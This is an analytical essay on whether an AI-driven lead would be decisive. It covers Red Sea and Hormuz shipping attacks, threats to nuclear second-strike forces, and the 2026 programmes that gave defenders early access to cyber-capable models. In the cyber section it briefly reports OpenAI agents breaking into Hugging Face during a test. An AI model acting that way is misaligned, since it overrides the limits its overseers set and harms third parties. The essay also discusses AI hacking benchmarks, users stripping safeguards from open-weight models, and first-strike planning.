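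In March 2025 the US tried to remove the threat at its source with a much heavier bombing campaign, Operation Rough Rider. Strikes on the first day reached seven provinces and killed 53 people. The campaign cost more than $1 billion, according to press estimates. It ended after 52 days, on 6 May, with a ceasefire brokered by Oman. The Houthis agreed to stop attacking American ships, but the agreement did not cover other countries' ships. Two months later they sank two merchant ships, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C, within days of each other. They attacked the Eternity C with sea drones carrying explosives and with rocket-propelled grenades, and four of its crew died or are presumed dead.

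The attacks on shipping stopped in October 2025, when a peace plan for Gaza took effect. The Houthis had also announced a pause after an earlier Gaza ceasefire, in January 2025. This suggests that politics influenced them more than bombing did, although the bombing may have made a pause more attractive. The bombing did win the technologically stronger side some safety for its own ships, through a bargain that left other ships exposed.

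Traffic did not recover when the attacks stopped. UKMTO, a British naval office that collects reports from merchant ships, counted only three attacks on Red Sea shipping in the first seven months of 2026 (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026). Yet only about 31 ships a day were using the strait that May. Shipping companies were evidently responding to the Houthis' ability to attack as well as to actual attacks.

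By then the region was at war again. On 20 July 2026 the Houthis announced a blockade of Saudi ports and ships, and in August a strike on a cargo vessel off Yemen reportedly killed three of its crew (Mostafa 2026, *Cargo vessel struck off Yemen's coast with casualties reported*). The waves of attacks seen in 2023 and 2024 did not recur. The Houthis said that other countries' ships could pass safely (cash.ch, *Huthi*). In early November traffic was about 28 to 35 ships a day. The Houthis had meanwhile advanced along Yemen's west coast and taken the port of Mokha.

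In mid-November the Houthis also retook Perim, an island in the strait. Three years after their first attacks, they were still the weaker side but held a stronger position on the strait than when they started. *Gli Houthi riconquistano le posizioni sullo Stretto di Bab el Mandeb* (2026), in the Italian trade paper Il Nautilus, points out that they can now board ships from armed speedboats and save their drones and missiles. It cites analysts who believe the Houthis are short of money and want to charge passing ships the same fees as the Suez Canal.

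### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

A larger naval conflict has since tested the same point. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran largely blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf. American forces bombed hardened missile sites along the coast with 5,000-pound bombs and sank 16 Iranian minelayers. On 4 May the US Navy began escorting merchant ships but paused the operation a day later. Two ceasefire arrangements broke down or lapsed, and fighting resumed in July.

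In the week to 7 August, ships with their transponders on crossed the Strait of Hormuz at about 4% of the pre-war rate, according to UKMTO. Some vessels switch their transponders off, so the true figure was probably higher. By late November the US was helping about 32 ships a day to cross, compared with about 138 daily crossings in 2025 (Khaleej Times, *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?*, 2026). Unidentified projectiles and explosions had hit 17 tankers since the start of the month. If the number of assisted crossings was about the same all month, roughly one ship was hit for every 50 assisted crossings, and the rate was somewhat lower if unassisted crossings are included. Many of the ships that were hit continued their voyages, but most traffic still stayed away, and more than 200 ships were anchored outside the strait.

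The US was also attacking shipping in these waters, and it found that much easier. Its blockade of Iranian ports had turned back 147 commercial vessels and disabled five by 7 November, according to an advisory from the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval office that warns merchant ships of threats (JMIC, 2026). The blockade, rather than Iran's attacks, accounts for some of the lost traffic. Still, each side could keep the other's trade off the sea more easily than it could protect its own or its friends', despite the wide technological gap between them.

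In 1991 the technological leader had to defeat an army in a known area. The Coalition chose when and where to strike, and a few surviving tanks made no difference once the rest had gone. In the Red Sea the leader had to prevent damage to thousands of commercial ships, and its opponent chose which ones to attack and when. Stopping 98% of the enemy, which would be a crushing victory in a desert war, may not be enough to bring the ships back.

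### Capability or will

A supporter of the claim can object that the US never really tried to defeat the Houthis. Perhaps it had the capability to win outright but lacked the will. A leader lacks capability if nothing it could do with its resources would achieve the goal, and it lacks will if something would but the leader doesn't think the goal is worth what that would take. The difference matters here because an AI lead adds capability directly, while its effect on will is less certain.

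The objection is strong for the Red Sea. The Gulf War also began with about six weeks of bombing, but it took hundreds of thousands of soldiers to finish it. No American army followed the 52 days of bombing in 2025. Most ships could sail around Africa, which added weeks and expense to the voyage, but shipowners and their customers around the world shared the expense.

Even full naval protection may have been possible. Suppose the 75 ships a day that used the strait before the war had sailed in convoys of 25, each with three warships, and had taken two days to pass the dangerous stretch. Six convoys would have been at sea at any time, requiring 18 warships. If each warship can be on station a third of the time, the navy needs 54. The US has fewer than 80 destroyers, so it could have done this with some help from allies, but it would have had to give up most of its destroyers' other missions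 to protect a route that the world could do without.

The other option was to occupy the places the Houthis launch their weapons from. Some of their drones can fly 1,800 kilometres, far enough to reach the strait from anywhere in the territory they hold, so clearing the coast alone would not have stopped the attacks. The US would have had to take and police a large, mountainous country in the middle of a civil war. It probably could have defeated the Houthis' main forces. It is much less clear that it could then have found every workshop and launcher, and its two decades of occupation in Afghanistan suggest it might not have.

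Events in the Strait of Hormuz make a lack of will a less satisfactory explanation. The strait's closure caused a global fuel crisis, and oil exporters inside the Gulf had no sea route around it. The US had far stronger reasons to restore traffic than it had in the Red Sea, and it committed an air campaign, a blockade and a daily escort effort. After nine months, traffic was still far below normal. The comparison is imperfect because Iran is a much stronger opponent than the Houthis. Defenders of the claim can also correctly reply that the US still hadn't occupied the Iranian coast. But that reasoning lets them attribute any failure short of total mobilisation to a lack of will, and then no war could count against the claim.

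Even if the failure in the Red Sea was entirely one of will, the offense–defense balance would still matter, because it affects the cost of defense and therefore whether the leader chooses to act. Suppose the leader is always able to keep a strait open, but doing so is worth $20 billion a year to it and would cost $60 billion. It sensibly chooses not to. If AI cuts the cost of its defenses to a fifth, the total falls to $12 billion and the leader goes ahead. But if drones also become five times cheaper and the attackers buy five times as many, the cost of keeping the strait open may return to about $60 billion, and the leader would again have reason not to act.

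Some of what holds leaders back would remain even if weapons became cheaper. Robots could spare the leader's own soldiers, but an occupation would still kill civilians and might bring in the enemy's allies. On the other hand, a leader would accept much greater harm and risk to prevent an attack that threatened its survival than to reopen a trade route. The Red Sea case is therefore better evidence about threats that a leader can tolerate than about threats to its survival.

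### From these wars to AI

Aschenbrenner and others expect AI to produce leads that could soon exceed the one in 1991. At the pace he predicts, a leader ten years ahead would have more than a century's advantage in military technology. Armies nearly that far apart have fought, mostly in colonial wars, but the weaker side had no weapon that could reach the stronger side's cities. There is no precedent for a leader a century ahead of an opponent that has drones and long-range missiles.

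The Red Sea case is weakest as evidence where the United States was short of ships and interceptors, because automated factories might fix that shortage. Aschenbrenner imagines "millions of missile interceptors", and a small fraction of those would give every merchant ship in the Red Sea its own air defense. If ships defended this way crossed safely for a few months, owners and insurers would probably return. The United States had vastly more money than the Houthis and much better technology. That lead was not enough, but AI might provide a far larger one.

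The two wars also show how a leader's advantages spread to its opponents. Guided weapons gave the Coalition much of its superiority in 1991. By 2023 a militia in one of the world's poorest countries was firing guided missiles, many of them Iranian, at ships. The interval was about 32 years, slightly longer than the lead Aschenbrenner attributes to the Coalition. If AI makes each year of lead worth decades, it may also let weaker actors acquire the leader's older weapons within a few years. The leader would have better weapons by then, but the older ones could still badly damage anything it had not learned to protect.

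The damage a leader can tolerate varies even more than the size of its lead. Nine sailors died in two years of attacks on Red Sea shipping, and life in the United States went on as before. If a rival launched 200 nuclear warheads and the same 2% got through, four would explode.

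## Nuclear retaliation against an AI leader

Holding losses to 2%, as in the Red Sea, would still be a disaster in a nuclear war, because four nuclear explosions could destroy four cities. To take advantage of this, a weaker state with nuclear weapons only has to convince the leader that some of them would get through, even if most would be stopped and the weaker state would lose the war.

To deter an AI leader with nuclear weapons, a rival needs a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Two states have a reason to strike quickly in a crisis if each can destroy the other only by firing first, but not if each can do so even after being hit. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* credits this distinction to the strategist Thomas Schelling. It describes missile submarines as the main guarantee of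 retaliation because they are hard to find.

In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed whether AI could take this ability away. Winter-Levy studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani is a former White House technology official. They explained that countries protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Britain relies only on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that can move between hiding places.

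Nuclear weapons let a poor state limit what a rich one can do to it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic resources. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on matters it considers vital. Winter-Levy says that a contest between nuclear powers depends less on resources than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. By the threshold worked out earlier, a leader with 1,000 times its rival's resources could defend itself even at *b* = 1/1,000. Either *b* is below 1/1,000 for nuclear attack, or most of the leader's resources can't be turned into defense.

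Lalwani names three ways to defeat a second strike. The leader could destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"), disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever the rival launched. It would probably need to combine these, with the defenses intercepting whatever survived the attack and was launched.

### The case that a large AI lead could do it

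Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Govind Pimpale (2026) makes a more modest argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in automated engineering might be enough, even without superintelligence or better robots.

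Pimpale argues that an attacker must meet six requirements at once: keep the victim from launching its missiles on warning of an attack, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks cost, not physics, has kept attackers from meeting all six together. He predicts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The AI leader could then afford satellites that search the oceans and the land, tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and missiles accurate enough to use very small warheads. Those smaller warheads might reduce deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands, a number he believes political leaders would find much easier to contemplate.

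In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale points out that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest kind. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, so only the weapons on a handful of submarines at sea would be in unknown locations.

Pimpale's argument about missile defense rests on the cost-exchange ratio. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses any spending race. If AI brings the interceptor down to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the attacker loses instead. But that requires a hundredfold fall in price, and Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold one. The interceptor would then cost as much as the missile, and the race would be even.

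The leader would also need more than one interceptor for each missile. The interceptors that now defend the United States against long-range missiles each have about a 55% chance of stopping a warhead. If their misses were independent, the leader would need six of them for a 99% chance of stopping one warhead. A submarine's missile can carry up to eight warheads, so the leader could need 48 interceptors per missile, which would cost $4.8 million even at $100,000 each. The leader could improve on this by putting many small interceptors on one rocket or by hitting the missile before its warheads separate, both of which Pimpale proposes.

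If the reversal happened, the lead would have changed the offense–defense balance rather than overpowered it. Suppose the rival builds 1,000 missiles for $1 billion. If interceptors cost $10 million each, a rich leader can still match the missiles one for one by paying $10 billion. The leader has then overpowered an unfavourable balance, since every missile the rival adds still costs the leader ten times what it costs the rival. If the lead brings the price of an interceptor down to $100,000, the leader pays $100 million and could win the race with a smaller budget than its rival's.

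The simple model can instead count the leader's cheaper interceptors as a larger *L*, but the distinction matters a great deal to a planner. If the leader's AI cut the price of interceptors fivefold, to $2 million, the leader would have a large engineering lead and still be on the losing side of the cost exchange. On Pimpale's argument, a large lead could therefore be decisive, but only if it flips the cost ratio, so the balance still matters.

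### Would costs fall that far?

Pimpale's main evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development is 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales are 21% to 22%. He considers most of the work in both categories to be mental work that AI could do. The remaining 31% to 51% pays for the manual labour, engineering and materials needed to make and launch the products.

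If AI made all research, administration and sales free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. For costs to fall tenfold, production costs would also have to drop by about two-thirds at one company and four-fifths at the other. Some production costs could fall, and Pimpale gives the example of the star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing. A star tracker can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Few are made, so the price of each has to cover a large share of the design and testing costs. If AI cut suppliers' engineering costs too, the savings would multiply along the supply chain.

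However, much of the saving on a star tracker would come from making more of them, which requires no AI. Both companies also spend heavily on developing new rockets, so their accounts probably overstate design's share of the price of a mass-produced interceptor. Pimpale also cites a measure of industries' exposure to AI, on which aerospace manufacturing is in the 70th percentile, about the same as real estate. Exposure means that AI can do some of the same tasks as the industry's workers, which is only weak evidence of how far prices would fall. This evidence seems to support a two- or threefold price reduction well, but a tenfold one requires several optimistic assumptions.

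Pimpale's estimate for a complete interceptor has a similar problem. The current American model costs about $70 million, and he expects AI to bring that down to about $3 million. But each one sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, which he doesn't expect AI to make much cheaper. The combined cost would fall from about $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold drop. The leader could get closer to his estimate by launching several interceptors from one site.

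An interceptor in orbit is useful only if it happens to be near the launch, so most of the constellation is always too far away to help. Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors and that stopping ten fired from the same spot takes 100,000. He estimates that 100,000 would cost about $20 billion, after savings from AI and cheaper rockets, or $2 billion for each extra missile the rival can fire from one place. Even if such a missile cost the rival $100 million, the leader would pay 20 times as much to stop it. This comparison somewhat understates the constellation's value to the leader, since the same interceptors guard against launches from everywhere on Earth. Still, the ratio favours the rival even at Pimpale's prices when the missiles come one after another from a submarine, the weapon most likely to survive a first strike.

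Money may not be the main obstacle. Without savings from AI, the 100,000 interceptors would cost roughly $250 billion to $310 billion, based on today's launch prices and the price per interceptor estimated for a similar American plan in the 1980s. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defense, so it could already buy them over several years if they worked as described. Yet Winter-Levy cites a figure of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a missile defense that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. The two estimates describe different systems, but a gap this large suggests that Pimpale's estimate leaves out a lot.

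### Finding every submarine

Cheap satellites can't find submerged submarines, because seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals. Navies listen for submarines instead, but only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and waves, animals and a growing number of merchant ships make noise there too. Submarines have also become so quiet that two of them occasionally collide. The attacker has to search an enormous area and find every submarine at about the same moment.

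Pimpale agrees that no single technology would make the oceans transparent and expects a combination to do it. Radar satellites might pick up the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface, and laser satellites might see down to 200 metres in clear weather. Once a satellite had found a submarine, underwater drones would follow it, and AI would combine all the signals. He thinks such a system could become practical within two to four years if AI removed the bottlenecks in designing and building it.

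Researchers who specialise in submarines are much more doubtful. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that only one of the technologies in this debate, the use of AI to process sound from passive sonar, improves detection, and that it does so gradually. The technologies that Sanchez finds do not improve it include sensors in space, on which much of Pimpale's plan depends. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because the technology for finding submarines also protects them. Russia and China keep theirs close to home, where they can install sensors, lay mines and send ships and aircraft against any American submarine that comes looking. A network of sensors is easier to maintain there than off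 a distant enemy's coast.

*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looked ahead to the 2050s, was less confident, warning that the task of keeping submarines hidden "may be insuperable". Submarines have failed to stay hidden before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and at first had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. One commander of the US Pacific Fleet later claimed to have known where all of them were. But that advantage seems to have gone. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that the US Navy could reliably find even China's submarines, which are noisier than Russia's.

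Forecasts of 20 years or more also assume roughly the usual pace of research. At the pace Aschenbrenner predicts, 20 years of research would take less than two. But faster research would not change the physical limits on sensing through seawater, and the leader would still have to build and place the sensors. The experts' view is therefore strong evidence against a near-term breakthrough but weaker evidence about what a far more capable AI might eventually invent.

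Missing one submarine would probably ruin the plan. Winter-Levy says it could carry up to 200 warheads. Pimpale's figures imply a maximum of 160, which makes no practical difference.

### Decoys, deception and the lack of a rehearsal

Mobile launchers look easier for AI to find. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and both countries parade their launchers in public, so AI has plenty of examples to learn from. In unclassified studies, the attacker usually bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so an AI that shrinks this area reduces the number of warheads required, even if it can't find the exact position.

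But the defender has simple countermeasures that don't require advanced AI. One is to drive launchers faster, which enlarges the area again. If a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and a satellite last saw it 10 minutes ago, it is somewhere within 5 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 80 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is four times as large, though a launcher that stays on roads has fewer places to go. The defender can also hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels, and build decoys.

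Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in a 2023 book that AI will benefit hiders more than seekers. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Herbert Lin's 2025 review of the book, explains why Geist doubts that more sensors and faster computers will reveal everything. The data may be wrong because of faulty sensors or deliberate deception, and to decide which data to ignore, an analyst needs a theory that the data cannot supply.

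His other reason comes from computer science. Many different situations can fit the same observations. If each of 50 vehicles could be either a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million billion possible combinations. When the clues about one vehicle depend on what the others are, there may be no quick way to find the right combination. Further observations rule out some combinations but also add to the computation, and in the worst cases the computing time grows faster than anyone can add computers.

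Lin points out that this applies only to the worst cases. Typical ones may be much easier, and an approximate answer is often good enough. These qualifications matter a lot for a general trying to follow an ordinary battle, but less for someone planning a first strike, because the rival would try to create the worst case and an approximate answer that misses one submarine could lead to the destruction of several cities.

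Geist also expects AI to improve the deceptions themselves. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines" as systems that combine AI-made fakes with false signals and radar deception. The defender knows its own forces better than the attacker does, so it can simulate the attack and check which tricks work. A leader with much better AI might see through a weaker defender's tricks, but if a decoy has the same shape, heat and movements as a real launcher, greater intelligence doesn't give the leader any more evidence to tell them apart.

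An attacker that disabled the command network would not need to find every weapon. Of the ways to prevent retaliation, this is the one AI seems most likely to help with soon, because much of the work is hacking. Winter-Levy sees cyberattacks on these networks as the area of greatest uncertainty. Disabling them could be hard, since the American network has more than 150 separate systems and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Even a successful attack may not stop retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and Russia is said to have a system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", for retaliating after the loss of its leaders. Pimpale expects such attacks only to delay a response, though a delay could still help an attacker that needs a few more minutes.

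All of these methods are weakened by the leader's inability to test them together in advance. It can test an interceptor against its own missile, but not against the rival's secret decoys. If it tested its malware on the rival's real command network, the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack. It could run thousands of simulations, but they would include only what it already knew about the rival. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To act on that report, the president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons under a plan that no one had ever tested from start to finish.

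### How many warheads would get through

A leader could respond that no single part of the plan has to be perfect. Suppose the rival has 400 warheads and a first strike destroys 95% of them, leaving 20. If missile defenses then stop 95% of those, one gets through on average. The table shows the results for other success rates, assuming each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

| First strike destroys | Defenses stop | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance that at least one does |
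|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 4 | 98% |
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 95% | 99.95% | 0.01 | 1% |

Pimpale treats missile defense as the part that makes the rest viable, because two good layers stop far more warheads than one. Without missile defense, even a 99% effective strike would leave four warheads. But with two layers that are each 95% effective, the leader still has a less than even chance of avoiding a nuclear explosion.

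The assumption that each warhead survives independently is also doubtful, because warheads on the same submarine survive or are destroyed together. If the 400 warheads were on four submarines with 100 each, and the leader had a 95% chance of destroying each submarine, the average number of survivors would still be 20, but there would be an 81% chance that none survived and a 19% chance that the leader faced at least 100. Any survivors would be launched from one or two places within minutes, which is the situation orbiting interceptors handle worst.

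The two layers could also fail for the same reason. The leader might use the same satellites and AI to find launchers and to guide interceptors, so the rival might weaken both by blinding the satellites. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival has a countermeasure the leader doesn't know about, and that the defenses would then stop only 10 of the 20 surviving warheads. The expected number of warheads that get through would rise from 1 to 1.9. The leader would find out whether the rival had such a countermeasure only after attacking.

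Whether one warhead is too many is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics believe that a first strike is pointless unless it destroys practically everything, because even 10% of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States, while American governments have long preferred "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that expected a nuclear attack within the hour might accept losing one city to avoid losing ten, but it seems much less likely to accept that in peacetime to prevent a danger that might never arise. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to be the aggressors in a new war.

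However, the leader might never have to fire. Pimpale considers a case where the leader builds its forces openly and the rival gives in. He also thinks that a government that had lost most of its weapons but few of its cities might negotiate, since a feeble retaliation would invite a much worse attack. So the rival's weapons have to survive, and its threat to use them has to be credible. The need for credibility is a real weakness in deterrence, but a leader that attacked and relied on this weakness could lose its own cities if the rival retaliated anyway.

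### Why the speed of AI progress matters

The rival's countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast other states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, a first strike might work before other states have adapted. A rival can quickly put up netting and send its launchers out of their garrisons, but adding missiles or building quieter submarines takes years.

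The leader would also need time, which Pimpale estimates at two to five years, to turn a sufficient AI lead into a working first-strike capability. He separately estimates three to five years for building the missile defenses, which suggests that two years is optimistic. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Even if the work took only two years, a rival seven months behind would match the AI the leader started with 17 months before the system was ready. The lead would have to grow a great deal while the system was being built, which Pimpale thinks could happen once AI speeds up its own development.

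A rival would also see tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit and have years to respond, as the Soviet Union did when it expanded its arsenal in reply to American plans for missile defense. The leader's best chance of surprise would come from software. If AI suddenly became much better at analysing images and signals that the leader already collected, the rival might not know of the change.

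A very fast takeoff would therefore make the window more likely to open and harder for the rival to notice. Governments would still need time to test weapons, change military plans and persuade themselves to act, especially when an error could destroy them. Winter-Levy expects these delays to outlast many of the technical obstacles, though nobody can say by how long.

Fear of a disarming strike may do harm even if the AI leader never becomes able to carry one out. A state that fears losing its second-strike capability can keep its forces on higher alert, let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or build an automatic system for retaliation. Each of these steps makes the state harder to disarm but also makes an accidental war more likely. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confidence nuclear-armed states have in their second strikes, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could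 speed up escalation. A leader that undermines that confidence to make itself safer may end up in greater danger. The rival might also sabotage the leader's AI projects before the lead grows too large.

### What the weaker side can still bargain with

Even perfect missile defense would stop only missiles. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that could approach a coastal city underwater, and a state might smuggle weapons into the leader's territory. Goldstein and Salib describe a more desperate threat, in which a weaker state promises to explode a large hidden stockpile on its own soil if the leader tries to destroy it. Enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter, which would reach the leader without any missile. The leader might doubt that a state would carry out this threat, because most of the immediate harm would fall on that state, but the leader would have to be very sure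 to ignore it.

Such threats protect only a few vital interests. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. Goldstein and Salib expect that an AI leader could win wars in third countries and push its rivals out of disputed regions, as long as it left their territory alone. A weaker state with a secure second strike could therefore lose most of its influence abroad and still be safe from conquest.

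The same reasoning applies to any weaker actor that can credibly threaten catastrophic retaliation, whatever the weapon. Such an actor cannot compel the leader, but it can make some of the leader's options too dangerous to use, which gives it something to trade. Pimpale's claim that a leading state has no incentive to sign a treaty from which only its rival would gain holds only once the rival is helpless. Until then, the leader gains from avoiding a war in which it might lose cities, and his longer essay accepts that this gives both sides a reason to negotiate. The weaker state would have to make concessions, and it would need protection in case the leader broke its word as the gap widened. One of his suggestions is that the leader place older missile designs, or even an AI model's weights, in escrow, to be handed to the weaker state if the leader cheats.

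## Giving defenders the strongest cyber models first

The nuclear case depends on an AI lead that no state has yet, but in cybersecurity, companies already have a lead and have used it for defense. In 2026 the American AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI built models that were much better at breaking into computers than any available to the public, and gave selected defenders the full capabilities first. The question is whether this head start gave defenders enough time to protect the systems attackers would target.

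### Who got the models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

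Anthropic shared the model with defenders through *Project Glasswing* (2026), whose launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay for the model. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, the freely available code that much of the internet runs on. It promised to publish its findings within 90 days.

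In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need tools like these. The programme had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of that number. In October Anthropic moved the members into a larger scheme that has three levels of access and takes applications from security professionals.

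OpenAI's programme for defenders is called Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, introduced two levels of access and a model specialised for security work, GPT-5.6-Cyber. For its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned instead to make the model widely available but restrict its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI said a group of testers would get those functions first, followed by approved defenders through a level called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for defenders with little money, such as local governments and community banks.

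Releasing a model with some functions blocked is riskier than withholding it, because an attacker who gets around the block can use those functions without delay. In June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. OpenAI says it has since trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. A leader also has to control its own models, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

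### How far ahead the defenders were

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber skill partly with a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to a small company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-defended companies.

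OpenAI was close behind, and by May its GPT-5.5 had also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined several cyber tests and found a wider gap, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. But OpenAI also restricts the cyber use of its models, so its progress does not directly help attackers. The head start depends mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. Developers can't monitor how people use these models or take them back after release, and users can often remove the safeguards easily.

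In July AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare.

The estimate has several weaknesses. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks that test one skill at a time. GLM-5.2 trailed by up to 7 months on the longer simulated attacks, but AISI has only a few of those and considers them weaker evidence. AISI also made little effort to draw out the open-weight models' full capabilities, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Above all, GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from November 2025 and February 2026, both weaker than Mythos Preview. Open-weight developers might take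 longer to match a jump as large as the one in April.

They took less than four months to match part of it. In July, British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on the same 32-step attack. The model's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records one success in 10 attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that an attempt of this length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, a real company might notice the failed attempts and lock the attacker out.

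In August Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, announced its successor, GLM-5.3, which it said was better than the newest public American models at finding known flaws but worse at exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, but admitted that it could not control how people used the model after that. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the closed models on Epoch AI's index. The index is probably the better guide, because it combines several tests and Z.ai was reporting its own scores. A head start of 4 to 7 months is therefore a reasonable working figure, near the low end of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic predicted in June.

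A lead of 4 to 7 months is small as a ratio of task lengths. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leading models could complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the models behind them could, although Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten the trend.

Even a small ratio can determine whether a particular attack works. On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy took five months to design and build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2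 Astra typically needed $168 of computing to break it.

For the test, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. One standard Windows protection was also off, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes a British official warning that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But if open-weight models follow GPT-6 Astra by 4 to 7 months, anyone will be able to run an equally capable attacker sometime between January and April 2027.

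### Finding, fixing and installing

To use the head start, defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and install it on every computer that runs the software. Several partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast with Mythos Preview as before. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to the project's first update (2026).

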